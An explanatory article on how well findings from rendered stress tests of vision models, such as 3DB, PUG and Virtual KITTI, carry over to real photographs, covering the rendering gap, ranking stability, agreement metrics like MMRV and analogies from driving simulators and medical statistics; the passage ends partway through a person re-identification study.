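# Which conclusions from rendered stress tests transfer to real images

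## What does a rendered stress test measure, and what is concluded from it?

A vision model takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the name of the object in view. Developers train it on many labelled images and usually report its accuracy, the share of correct answers on photographs they kept out of training. ResNet-18, a small and much-studied image classifier, scores 69.8% on the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures sorted into a thousand classes. A user cannot tell from that number whether the classifier misses objects at odd angles, in poor light, or against an unfamiliar background.

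In a rendered stress test, the tester places a digital object in a computer-generated scene, changes chosen properties of the scene, runs the trained model on each resulting image and records where it fails. Researchers call these properties factors and usually vary pose, lighting, background and texture. Most people who rely on vision models use them on photographs, so the test's value depends on which of its findings also hold for photographs.

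### The parts of a test

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman et al., 2021) describes a free software tool from researchers at MIT and Microsoft for running rendered stress tests. The tool's workflow is a good guide to how such tests generally run.

The tester first collects 3D models of objects that the classifier should recognise, and environments to put them in. A 3D model is a mesh, a surface made of small flat pieces, with colour and material attached. An environment can be a fully modelled room or a panoramic photograph that surrounds and lights the object; Leclerc and colleagues downloaded 408 such panoramas. The tester then lists the factors to vary and gives each one a range. Some factors change the scene before it is rendered, such as the object's orientation, the camera's position or the surface texture. Others change the finished picture, for instance by adding noise. An example in the 3DB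 manual page *Writing a configuration file* lets the object turn a full circle about each of its three axes, from −3.14 to 3.14 radians.

A search policy then picks the settings to render. Random search draws a fixed number of them from the ranges. Grid search steps through evenly spaced values of every factor, so the number of images grows quickly. Ten angles about each of three axes make 1,000 images for one object on one background, and adding ten camera distances makes 10,000. Leclerc and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to render each image of a complex scene, so they spread the work over many processor cores.

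For each setting, the renderer traces rays of light through the scene to compute the image that a camera in that position would record. 3DB uses Blender, a free graphics program, by default. The classifier labels the image, and the software checks the label against the object's true class. The software can then log the image, the prediction and the exact value of every factor, and a tester can sort the log as needed.

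The beginner's guide to 3DB includes a small example that renders a cup at random orientations and distances on various backgrounds and tests ResNet-18 on the images. A short script then groups the results by background and prints the accuracy and most frequent answer for each. One of the example files specifies 20 random draws. An accuracy near 50% on 20 images has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a small difference between two backgrounds could easily be due to chance.

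A rendered stress test measures average accuracy over the settings the tester chose. Sampling all orientations uniformly gives an upside-down mug as much weight as an upright one, but people seldom photograph upside-down mugs. The average would therefore differ from accuracy on ordinary photographs even if the renders were indistinguishable from real pictures.

Researchers now test more than classifiers in this way. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, on 1,378 Blender frames of rooftop solar installation and vehicle repair. Some questions ask the model to read off a fact, such as the number where a tape measure meets a solar panel. Others ask whether the picture would be acceptable as proof that a worker did the job. The factual questions need no hand labeling because the software already holds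 the true measurements.

### Why testers render

Researchers test models on rendered images mainly because they can control what the images show. A team from Meta, the Mila institute and the Université de Montréal noted in *PUG* (2023) that the viewpoint or time of day in a photograph is hard to change afterwards. The team used the Unreal game engine to produce 215,040 animal images, covering every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations. Each image took about one second to render, so 64 graphics processors finished the set in roughly an hour.

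The same control takes a lot of work to achieve in photographs. For *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) wanted real pictures in which only one factor differed from the training images. They searched the web with phrases such as "car+hotdog", removed by hand any pictures in which nothing or more than one thing was unusual, and marked the position and 3D pose of each object. This took about 15 minutes an image, or more than 650 hours for the 2,632 pictures they collected. They dropped two classes, bottles and televisions, because they couldn't find enough suitable pictures. In the extended version, *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported around 2,000 hours of work for 7,983 images. They also added partly hidden objects as a factor, and made those images by pasting cut-out animals, plants and people over existing photographs, so the benchmark includes some edited images although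 it was built to avoid artificial ones.

Image generators are an easier way to get realistic images, but *PUG* notes that a generator may ignore part of its instructions. A renderer follows its settings exactly, so a tester can attribute a change in the tested model's answer to a change in the scene.

Control over the scene matters most when the tester wants to know what a model bases its answer on. Suppose nearly all the elephants in a training set stand on grassland. A classifier could then score well by recognising grass. This dependence on a property that does not define the class is called cue reliance, or a shortcut. In the *PUG* images, the same digital elephant can stand on a road in one picture and in a museum in the next. If the model names it on the road but misses it in the museum, *PUG* argues, the change of background caused the failure. With photographs of two different elephants,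 differences between the animals could also explain the failure.

The argument is sound for those two renders, provided that only the background changed, which is hard to arrange. In many of the 3DB scenes, a panorama both surrounds and lights the object, so a new panorama also changes the light and the shading on the elephant.

### The rendering gap

Renders are unusual images for a model trained on photographs. If the model misses a rendered elephant in a museum, the cause could be the unusual setting or the rendering itself. The rendering gap measures the effect of rendering as the model's score on renders minus its score on matching real images. A negative gap means the model scores lower on the renders.

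As a first precaution against the problem, Leclerc and colleagues rendered each object in an easy pose on a plain white background before varying anything, and measured the model's accuracy on these images (clean-render accuracy). They compared this with the same ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet photographs of each class. The figures for eight of their 16 classes are below, along with differences and averages calculated from them.

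| Object | Clean renders (%) | ImageNet photographs (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 96.8 | 82.0 | +14.8 |
| Baseball | 100.0 | 66.0 | +34.0 |
| Bowl | 17.5 | 84.0 | −66.5 |
| Drill | 63.3 | 40.0 | +23.3 |
| Golf ball | 95.0 | 82.0 | +13.0 |
| Hammer | 65.6 | 54.0 | +11.6 |
| Lemon | 100.0 | 76.0 | +24.0 |
| Mug | 13.4 | 42.0 | −28.6 |
| Average | 69.0 | 65.8 | +3.2 |

The two averages nearly agree, but each object's accuracy on renders differs from its accuracy on photographs by at least 11 points. These differences do not isolate the effect of rendering, because the photographs and renders also differ in other ways. An ImageNet baseball may be small, blurred or in somebody's glove, while the rendered one sits alone on white. That probably explains why most of the renders were easier to classify, but not why the classifier missed the rendered bowl more than 80% of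 the time under conditions that should have made it easy. Either this particular digital bowl does not look enough like a real one to the network, or the network needs surroundings that the white background removed. The clean renders cannot distinguish between these explanations. The same problem affects the mug, which Leclerc and colleagues went on to study in most depth.

Some of the gap between rendered and real images comes from scanning real objects into 3D models. Scanning works poorly for shiny materials because it tends to store reflections as part of the object's colour, and Leclerc and colleagues adjusted their scanned textures by hand to compensate. The conference version of their work, *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2022), adds that the method needs high-quality 3D models and that a realistic scene may need more than one object in front of a background. Perrault and colleagues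 tried to narrow the gap by simulating phone cameras. They gave each frame the lens of a plausible phone, put 15% of frames out of focus and simulated hand shake in another 15%, then added sensor noise and image compression.

Researchers have openly doubted whether such care is enough. Zhao and colleagues wrote in *OOD-CV* that, for tests using laboratory recordings or synthetic images, "it remains unclear if the conclusions made transfer to real-world scenarios". They were introducing a rival benchmark made of photographs, so they had a reason to press the point, but people who build rendered tests share the worry. Leclerc and colleagues made avoiding simulation artifacts a design goal and photographed real objects to check whether they had met it. Five years later, Perrault and colleagues still write that it is often difficult to know whether results from simulation carry over.

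### What testers conclude

Testers draw four main kinds of conclusion from a log of renders, and a fifth that builds on them.

The simplest conclusion is a score. For example, one might conclude from *RealityBench* that the best models read a tape measure to within an eighth of an inch about a third of the time. This is an absolute claim, meaning a claim about the size of a number, so if models perform differently on rendered images than on real ones, the score will be off by that difference for real images.

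A ranking of models is a claim about their order, such as that Gemini 3.8 Flash reads facts off a work scene more accurately than Gemma 4 31B. Perrault and colleagues measured 0.84 for Gemini and 0.79 for Gemma on a scale that ends at 1. Rankings can be weak for reasons unrelated to rendering. On the question of whether a picture is acceptable, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.61 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.58, but the uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero, and the researchers placed both in the same top group. These results therefore don't establish that Astra beats Opus on this task, even on rendered images.

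Another kind of conclusion concerns the direction of a factor's effect. For example, the further the camera rolled to one side, the more often models called an upright tape measure crooked, a pattern that appeared in 23 of the 26 models. A conclusion about direction could still be right for photographs even if models called upright tapes crooked far less often there than in renders, where they did so 75% of the time.

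Testers also name the worst poses, as in "The classifier does worst on a mug when its inside is in view." Engineers find this kind of conclusion the easiest to act on, because they learn from it which photographs to collect. It is also more specific than a conclusion about the direction of an effect, so a tester can be right that unusual angles hurt performance and still pick out the wrong angles.

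The fifth kind is a claim about a hidden cue, such as that the classifier recognises a mug partly by the coffee in it. The tester first needs to show that a factor has an effect, here that the model's answer changes with the liquid in the cup, and then needs to explain that effect. The explanation can be wrong even when the effect is real. A classifier that misses the elephant in the museum may have relied on grassland, or the exhibits behind the animal may have made its outline harder to find. Either would lower the score against that background, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

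All these kinds of conclusions tend to lose their qualifications when they are repeated elsewhere. A plain-language page on Microsoft's tool *3DB* introduces its findings as results from the coffee mug example, but one of them reads "ImageNet pretrained models are sensitive to texture". The texture experiment behind that line used a single network, ResNet-18, and only rendered objects.

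## Why might a comparison carry over when an accuracy figure does not?

Suppose a classifier scores 12 points lower on renders than on matching photographs. A tester who has only renders would underestimate its accuracy on photographs without knowing it. If a second classifier also scores 12 points lower on renders, the difference between the two is the same on both kinds of image, so the tester can still pick the better one from renders alone. Testers therefore expect relative claims, such as "A beats B", to transfer better than absolute claims, such as "A is 62% accurate". The expectation depends on the two models having similar gaps, and they may not.

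### The gap equation

Write R(A) for model A's score on real images and S(A) for its score on renders. The rendering gap is d(A) = S(A) − R(A), so the rendered score equals the real score plus the gap. Subtracting the same expression for model B gives:

S(A) − S(B) = [R(A) − R(B)] + [d(A) − d(B)]

The margin between two models on rendered images equals their margin on real images plus an error. That error is the difference between the two models' gaps, where a model's gap is its accuracy on rendered images minus its accuracy on real ones. Any part of the gap that both models share cancels, however large it is, so only the model-specific parts affect the comparison. The order of the models flips when the error has the opposite sign to the real margin and is larger in magnitude.

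Here is an invented example with three models.

| Model | Real score | Rendered score | Gap | Gap minus the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | −20 | −5 |
| B | 74 | 57 | −17 | −2 |
| C | 70 | 62 | −8 | +7 |

The shared gap, which is the average of −15 points, doesn't affect the ranking, but the model-specific gaps in the last column do. A leads B by 6 points on real images, and its gap is 3 points worse than B's, so it still leads by 3 on renders. A leads C by 10 points on real images, but its gap is 12 points worse than C's, so C leads A by 2 on renders. C also overtakes B. A tester who chose a model from these renders would pick C, which is 10 points less accurate than A on real images.

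When two models score close together on real images, a small difference in their gaps between real and synthetic scores can reverse their order. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from drone photography. Its synthetic pictures came from image generators, so it bears on rendering only indirectly, but the arithmetic is the same. The study ran four object detectors on 1,610 real drone photographs and 446 generated images, and scored them by average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false alarms. On the photographs, Faster R-CNN came first with 20.45 and RF-DETR second with 19.13. Both scored higher on the generated images, but Faster R-CNN gained 5.9 points and RF-DETR gained 20.0. That 14-point difference in gaps was much larger than the 1.3-point lead on photographs, and Faster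 R-CNN fell from first place to last. The photographs came from a public collection of traffic scenes, while the generated images showed scenes such as fires and illegal fishing, so part of each gap probably reflects the difference in subject matter.

A ranking can also stay the same when systems' scores change by different amounts. In the other case that Zhi and colleagues studied, four systems searched drone images for debris on roads. All four did worse on the generated images than on the photographs, and the weakest lost the most. The best system, Gemini 3.5 Flash, led the weakest, Rex-Omni, by 0.275 on the photographs and by 0.405 on the generated images (on a scale from 0 to 1). Rex-Omni's score fell by 0.13 more than Gemini's, but Gemini was already ahead, so the order stayed the same.

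### Distortions that keep the order

A ranking can stay the same even when the models have different gaps between real and rendered scores. If rendering halved every score, the three models in the example would get 40, 37 and 35. Their gaps would be −40, −37 and −35, but A would still come first. More generally, the order holds whenever a single rising (monotone) curve converts every model's real score into its rendered score. The curve can be steeper in some places than in others, so some margins between models may grow and others shrink.

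A swap can happen only if a model departs from the curve, as C does in the example. A model might do so for an ordinary reason, such as relying on fine surface texture. It would then probably lose more accuracy on a smooth digital surface than a model that relies on outline, even if the two score equally well on photographs.

Comparisons can also fail to carry over when accuracy on the renders is near 0% or 100%. If the renders are easy enough for two models to answer everything correctly, a 6-point margin between them on real images becomes a tie. The same can happen between classes of object. ResNet-18 scored 100% on Leclerc and colleagues' clean renders of both baseballs and lemons, although its accuracy on photographs of the two differed by 10 points. It scored only 13.4% on clean renders of the mug. No change of lighting could lower that figure by more than 13.4 points, so a factor that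 lowers accuracy by 20 points on photographs would have to look weaker on these renders. Testers can see when scores are near these limits and add easier or harder renders, but they need real images to detect a model-specific gap.

### Factors and poses

The equation works for factors too. Now there is one model, and the comparison is between two settings of the scene:

S(dim) − S(bright) = [R(dim) − R(bright)] + [d(dim) − d(bright)]

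Suppose dim light lowers a model's accuracy on photographs from 80% to 72%, and the model scores lower on renders than on photographs by 20 points in bright light and 15 in dim light. The rendered scores are then 60% and 57%, so the measured drop shrinks from 8 points to 3 but is still a drop. If the gap in dim light were only 10 points, the model would score 62% on dim renders, and dim light would seem to help. This could happen if the renderer leaves out the grainy noise that real cameras add in the dark, because dim renders would then be cleaner than dim photographs. The measured effect keeps the right sign unless the gap between renders and photographs changes enough from one condition to the other to outweigh the real effect.

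A claim that model A copes with dim light better than model B compares two effects, each the difference between two scores. It carries over to real images only if dimming the light changes the gap between rendered and real scores by a similar amount for both models. Evidence that dim light lowers accuracy in general is therefore easier to carry over than evidence about which model's accuracy it lowers more.

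Claims about the single worst pose are the least likely to transfer. For such a claim to transfer on a grid of 1,000 orientations, the pose that scores lowest on photographs must also score lowest on renders. Any of the other 999 can displace it if its score drops enough on renders, perhaps because the scan of the object has a flaw that shows only from below. Picking the lowest of 1,000 rendered scores also tends to select poses that score much lower on renders than on photographs, so the chosen pose will usually turn out less bad on photographs, even if the differences average zero over all poses. Broader claims, such as that views from below are harder than side views, are safer because they average over many poses and some of the differences cancel.

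### Absolute and relative validity in driving simulators

Driving-simulator researchers have used the same distinction for more than forty years. In *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car*, Blaauw (1982) had experienced and inexperienced drivers drive along a straight road in a fixed-cabin simulator and in a real car fitted with measuring equipment. He tested the simulator for absolute validity, meaning that it gave the same numerical values as the road, and relative validity, meaning that differences between conditions had the same order and direction. He found both for speed control but only relative validity for steering. He attributed the steering result to drivers not feeling sideways movement in the fixed cabin.

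Later researchers disagreed about what "relative" should mean. As Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues (2016) recount in *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance*, some kept Blaauw's requirement of the same order and direction, while others also required differences of the same size. In the gap equation, equal differences require the same gap in every condition. Equal order only requires that the gaps differ by less than the real margins, or differ in a way that widens them. A simulator can easily meet the weaker definition and fail the stronger one, so saying only that it has relative validity is ambiguous. Klüver and colleagues adopted the stronger definition. They also point out that the kind of validity a study needs depends on its purpose. Comparing two dashboard designs usually requires only relative validity, but choosing when a driver-assistance system should intervene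 requires absolute validity. A developer who requires 95% accuracy before releasing a vision model also needs absolute validity.

To check whether a difference is the same across settings, researchers usually test for an interaction, meaning that the effect of a condition depends on where it was measured. *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* illustrates both the method and its weakness. Drivers took a placebo, 10 mg or 20 mg of dronabinol, a form of the active substance in cannabis, and drove both on the road and in a simulator. The main measure was how much the car weaved within its lane, in centimetres, and a second was how many seconds the driver took to react when the car ahead changed speed.

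| Measure | Where | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving (cm) | Road | 19.6 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| Weaving (cm) | Simulator | 20.3 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| Reaction to car ahead (s) | Road | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Reaction to car ahead (s) | Simulator | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.73 |

Weaving increased with the dose in both settings, by about 2.5 cm on the road and 3 cm in the simulator at the higher dose. Drivers reacted most slowly on the lower dose on the road, but on the higher dose in the simulator. The interaction test was not significant (p = 0.40), so chance alone could easily produce a discrepancy of this size. But with only about a dozen drivers, the test could reliably detect only large differences, so its result is weak evidence that the effects were the same in both settings. *Beyond Basics*, a later simulator study, nevertheless describes absolute validity as a lack of statistical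 differences between simulator and road, a standard that smaller studies are more likely to meet.

*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 studies that compared simulated and on-road driving directly. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of them and neither in a third. The reviewers expected realism to explain the difference, but found no straightforward relationship between realism and validity. An earlier survey, *Driving simulator validity*, reports that mid-level simulators generally gave absolute validity for drivers' choice of route and relative validity for speed and steering, so the same simulator can support different claims about different behaviours.

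*Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* reports that results from different driving simulators largely agreed with each other but bore little relation to an expert assessor's scores of the same people on the road. Two renderers could likewise agree with each other but poorly predict results on real photographs if both leave out the same features of those photographs.

### Is the gap shared in points or in proportion?

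A shared gap usually means that rendering shifts every score by the same number of points, but rendering could instead multiply scores or errors by a common factor. The difference matters when a tester uses a factor's effect on renders to predict its effect on photographs. Suppose dim light lowers a model's accuracy on renders from 60% to 45%, and the model scores 80% on bright photographs. If the loss in points carries over, the model will score 65% on dim photographs. If the proportion of correct answers lost carries over, it will score 60%. If errors grow by the same factor as on the renders, where they rose from 40% to 55%, it will score 72.5%. All three assumptions predict that dim light lowers accuracy, but the predicted loss ranges from 7.5 to 20 points.

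Medical statisticians face the same problem when they apply a drug trial to patients unlike those in the trial, and have argued about it for decades. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, give the example of a blood-pressure treatment that multiplies the risk of a stroke by 0.6 in patients at mild and at moderate risk alike. The treatment lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second, so only the ratio carries over between the groups. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) describes a drug that raises the risk of a side effect from 2% to 3% in a trial. For people whose risk is already 10%, an investigator who assumes a constant ratio of risks would predict 15%, while one who assumes a constant ratio of the chances of avoiding the side effect would predict 10.9%.

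A treatment's effect generally cannot be the same in two populations both as a ratio and as a difference. Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson (2022) prove this with simple algebra in *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population*. If a treatment multiplies the average outcome by k in both populations, it changes that outcome by (k − 1) times the starting level. That change is the same in both only if the treatment has no effect (k = 1) or the populations start from the same level. A rendering gap means renders and photographs start from different levels, so for any factor that has an effect, at most one of the ratio and the difference can carry over exactly.

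Statisticians have not settled whether it is better to carry over differences or ratios. Colnet and colleagues favour the difference, because carrying it to a new population requires adjustment only for characteristics that change the treatment's effect, whereas a ratio generally requires adjustment for everything that predicts the outcome. According to Dahabreh and colleagues, epidemiologists tend to trust ratios more, but there is no logical reason to do so as a general rule, and each case should be judged on its own. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) also report, in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, that critics have challenged the arguments that differences are less stable than ratios.

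*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) offers a more specific answer. It revives a 1958 proposal by Sheps, which for a harmful treatment compares the proportions of people who escape harm with and without the treatment. The paper shows that this ratio stays stable between groups of patients under certain biological conditions. An equivalent condition for rendered tests would be that dim light makes a model fail on a fixed share of the images it would otherwise get right, and corrects none of its errors. In the example above that share is a quarter, so the predicted accuracy on dim photographs would be 60%. Whether real factors behave this way has to be tested.

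Measuring a drop in accuracy in percentage points or as a share of correct answers gives the same direction for one factor's effect, but the choice can change which of two effects is larger. If dim light takes model A from 80% to 64% and model B from 40% to 30%, A loses more points (16 versus 10), but B loses a larger share of its correct answers (25% versus 20%). A tester who calls B more robust should say which measure they used.

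### Measuring agreement

Pearson's correlation is the most common measure of how well real and rendered scores agree. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when real scores are plotted against rendered ones. Adding the same amount to every rendered score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change it, so scores of 80, 74 and 70 correlate perfectly with 40, 37 and 35.

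Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two other problems with Pearson's correlation. They wanted a robot simulator, with physics as well as images, that would show developers which of two control programs is better, and did not need it to reproduce real success rates exactly. Pearson's correlation wrongly penalizes such a simulator if it ranks the programs correctly but its scores follow a curve, not a straight line, when plotted against real success rates. It also ignores the range of the scores, so when several programs perform almost equally well, small random differences can change the correlation drastically.

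Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, so any distortion that preserves the models' order leaves it at 1. Kendall's correlation is the number of model pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Both measures treat a swap between two nearly equal models the same as a swap between a good model and a bad one.

Li and colleagues proposed mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to fix this. When rendered tests rank two models in the wrong order, the size of the violation is the gap between the models' scores on real tests. Each model is assigned its largest violation, and MMRV is the average of these over all models. The best possible value is zero.

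In the earlier example, one pair of models (A and B) is in the right order on renders and two are in the wrong order, so Kendall's correlation is (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3. The models' ranks are 1, 2, 3 on real images and 2, 3, 1 on renders, so the Spearman correlation is −0.5. The largest violations are 10 points for A, 4 for B and 10 for C, and their mean, the MMRV, is 8 points.

Now add a fourth, much weaker model that scores 20 on real images and 10 on renders.

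| Measure | Models A, B and C | With the weak fourth model |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | −0.29 | 0.98 |
| Spearman | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Kendall | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| MMRV (points) | 8 | 6 |

The original three models are unchanged, and the worst of them still scores highest on the renders. But the weak model scores far below the others on both tests, which is enough to raise Pearson's correlation almost to 1. A high correlation across models of very different quality shows that a test can separate good models from bad ones, but it is poor evidence that the test can choose among the good ones, which is usually what a buyer or developer needs.

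MMRV does help when ranks alone are misleading. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a comparison of robot simulators, reports two tests that each ranked one of five control programs two places too high. Spearman's correlation is 0.7 for both, but MMRV is 0.102 for the first and 0.023 for the second, because the first test misordered programs whose performance on real robots differed much more.

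But MMRV also depends on the spread of scores. It cannot exceed the distance between the best and worst real scores. For models A, B and C, a complete reversal of the order would give 8.7 points, so 8 is close to the worst possible result, though it might look small on a scale up to 100. Renders that gave all three models the same score, and so carried no information about their order, would get 5.3. In a real example, the drone detectors' MMRV works out at about 1.8 points, or 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the best detector on photographs came last on the generated images. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same MMRV of 0.018 for a robot simulator, along with a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911, as evidence of strong agreement. The agreement may well be strong, but a reader needs the spread of the real scores to judge either number.

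*A Practical Recipe* adds a measure of a model's sensitivity to each factor. It takes the model's accuracy under its least harmful factor, subtracts its accuracy under the factor in question, and divides by the difference in accuracy between the least and most harmful factors. The least harmful factor always gets 0 and the most harmful gets 1. This lets researchers compare the pattern of weaknesses on rendered and real images even when the overall scores differ. However, the measure doesn't show how much the factors matter, since accuracies of 79, 78 and 77 produce the same sensitivities as 79, 50 and 21.

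### Preserved, reversed or unresolved

Every score comes from a limited number of images, so some apparent swaps are due to chance. Zhi and colleagues measured this uncertainty in their road-debris test with a bootstrap. They redrew the test set 10,000 times, picking the same number of images at random with repeats allowed, and recalculated the margin between each pair of models each time. The middle 95% of a pair's margins formed its interval. They did this separately for real and generated images, and scored every model on the same draws so that a hard batch affected all of them alike. They called a pair preserved if both intervals were on the same side of zero, reversed if they were on opposite sides, and unresolved if either included zero.

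Suppose the scores of models A, B and C come from 500 photographs and 10,000 renders. The table shows approximate 95% intervals for each margin, assuming that the models make their errors independently. (Models tested on the same images often fail on the same ones, in which case the true intervals would be narrower.)

| Pair | Margin on photographs | Margin on renders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
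| A − B | +6 (0.8 to 11.2) | +3 (1.6 to 4.4) | Preserved |
| A − C | +10 (4.7 to 15.3) | −2 (−3.4 to −0.6) | Reversed |
| B − C | +4 (−1.6 to 9.6) | −5 (−6.4 to −3.6) | Unresolved |

In the correlations, the pair B and C counts as a failure of the renders, but 500 photographs are too few to show that B is really better than C. More renders would not help. If the real margin is 4 points, the tester would need roughly 970 photographs to bring the lower end of the interval above zero. With 500 renders, all three pairs would be unresolved, because the margins on the renders are all small.

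The road-debris test used 76 photographs and 200 generated images. Of the six pairs of systems, Zhi and colleagues found three preserved, none reversed and three unresolved. All three preserved pairs involved Gemini, which came first in every one of the 10,000 bootstrap rounds on both sets. This is good evidence that the generated images can be used to identify the best system for this task. It is much weaker evidence about the order of the other three systems, even though their scores fell in the same order on both sets. Zhi and colleagues did not run the bootstrap on the drone detectors, so the three swapped pairs there are based on single scores. The margins on real images in those pairs were between 1.3 and 2.2 points, and some of the pairs might turn out to be unresolved.

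A bootstrap over images can make the result of a rendered test look more certain than it is. If a tester renders 10,000 pictures from 3D models of three mugs, resampling the pictures will give a very narrow interval, but that interval will apply only to those three mugs. To learn about mugs in general, the tester should also resample the models, and with only three of them the interval will be wide.

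## Do accuracy figures and model rankings match between rendered and real test sets?

Researchers in several fields have run the same models on artificial and real test sets. The scores on the two rarely matched unless the researchers had tuned the models to bring the scores closer. The models' rankings agreed much better, as long as all the models had been trained on the same images. When some models had been trained on renders and others on photographs, their ranking on a rendered test set was often the reverse of their ranking on real images.

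### One classifier on eight kinds of object

In the clean-render comparison by Leclerc and colleagues, ResNet-18's average accuracy on eight kinds of object was nearly the same on renders as on photographs, but its accuracy on single kinds, such as bowls and baseballs, differed widely between the two. The renders were also a poor guide to which kinds the network finds hard. Of the 28 pairs that the eight kinds form, 15 have the same order by accuracy on renders and photographs, 11 have the opposite order, and two contain a tie. Kendall's correlation works out at about 0.15, close to the 0 expected for unrelated orders. Bowls account for six of the 11 reversals because they have the second-lowest accuracy on renders and the highest on photographs. Without them, the correlation would be 0.45.

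The disagreement may come from the choice of objects as well as from rendering. Leclerc and colleagues used one 3D model of each kind of object, such as a single bowl, while ImageNet's photographs show many different bowls. A researcher who photographed only one real bowl might also happen to pick one that the network misclassifies unusually often. Testing several 3D models of each kind would have shown how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of object.

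### Car trackers on cloned videos

To remove such differences in content, *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (Gaidon, Wang and colleagues, 2016) rebuilt five real driving videos as renders, called clones. The videos came from KITTI, a public collection that a car with cameras and a laser scanner recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany. The recordings include the positions of the camera and the surrounding cars, so the researchers could place digital cars at the same positions in the Unity game engine and move a virtual camera along the same path. They added trees, buildings and side roads by hand and set the sun's position by comparing shadows.

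They then ran two trackers on each video and its clone. A tracker finds the cars in each frame and links each car's detections across frames. Both trackers used the same car detector, trained on photographs. DP-MCF links the detections by solving an optimisation problem, and MDP uses linking rules learned from real videos. The main score, multi-object tracking accuracy, is 100% minus penalties for missed cars, false alarms and confused identities.

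| Video | DP-MCF, real (%) | DP-MCF, clone (%) | MDP, real (%) | MDP, clone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| 0002 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 80.7 | 81.1 |
| 0006 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| 0018 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| 0020 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Average | 81.7 | 82.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 |

The average scores on real videos and clones differ by 0.5 points for DP-MCF and 0.1 for MDP. The rankings also match. MDP scores higher on four of the real videos and their clones, while DP-MCF scores higher on both versions of video 0018, which shows a road through a forest. Gaidon and colleagues concluded that the gap between real and virtual worlds is small for such systems.

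The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gaidon and colleagues tuned the trackers to bring the scores together. A tracker has settings, such as how confident the detector must be before the tracker accepts a car. For each real video and its rendered clone, they searched for one group of settings that would score well on both and keep the two scores close. The core of the quantity they maximised was R + S − |R − S|, where R is the real video's score and S is the clone's. This equals twice the lower score, so raising only the higher score did not increase it. A tester who has only renders cannot repeat this tuning, because it requires the score on the real video.

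*Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) repeated the experiment with a newer detector and DP-MCF, once with the original clones and once with more realistic ones. The real videos, the detector and the tracker were the same both times, so only the tuned settings could change a real video's score. On video 0001, the real score was 86.3% with the settings tuned for the old clone and 89.9% with those tuned for the new one. That 3.6-point difference is larger than any gap they found between a real video and its clone, which was 0.8 points at most. They conclude that for every pair of real video and clone there are settings that make both scores high and similar, which does not mean that a tracker with settings fixed in advance would score the same on both.

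Even with tuning, Gaidon and colleagues matched only the overall score. On the clone of video 0001, DP-MCF's detector found fewer of the cars than on the original (79.5% against 85.5%), but more of its detections were correct (98.4% against 93.1%), and the two changes nearly cancelled. Its boxes also overlapped the true boxes less on the clones (78.9% on average, against 85.7%). Gaidon and colleagues mainly blame the human annotators of the real videos, who often drew boxes slightly too large and treated half-hidden cars inconsistently, whereas software computed the clones' labels exactly. If they are right, better graphics would not remove the part of the rendering gap that comes from the real videos' labels.

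Cabon and colleagues also ran two pre-trained networks on the videos without tuning them to each real video and its clone. One of them, GANet, estimates distances from the images of two side-by-side cameras. Its average error was 24% to 40% lower on the clones than on the real videos in four scenes, and 15% higher in the fifth. Nine of the ten pairs of scenes had the same order of difficulty on real videos and clones, and the two scenes in the other pair had nearly equal errors on the real videos (1.58 and 1.64 pixels).

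The other network, SfmLearner, estimates distance from a single camera. Its average relative error on the real videos was 18.7% in scene 01 and 10.8% in scene 02. On the old clones the errors were 19.8% and 15.7%, so scene 02 was still easier. The new clones have more realistic graphics, but the errors on them were 20.1% and 22.6%, which made scene 02 the harder one and put its error further from the real value. This is one network on two scenes, but it suggests that a renderer that looks more realistic to people may not make a more accurate test.

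### Ten algorithms for finding a person

Person re-identification programs search surveillance pictures for a person shown in a query picture. Real test sets for this task are small and raise privacy concerns, so in *Is Synthetic Dataset Reliable for Benchmarking Generalizable Person Re-Identification?*, Kang (2022) asked whether a rendered set could replace them. Earlier researchers had found similar trends for three algorithms on real images and on a rendered set called PersonX, but Kang thought three algorithms and a rough comparison were not enough to settle the question.

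Kang trained ten algorithms on each of five image collections, three real and two rendered. The tests used three real sets (Market-1501, MSMT17 and CUHK03) and one rendered set, ClonedPerson, in which digital characters wear outfits copied from photographs. Kang never tested an algorithm on the collection it was trained on. The main score is the share of queries for which the algorithm's top match is the right person.

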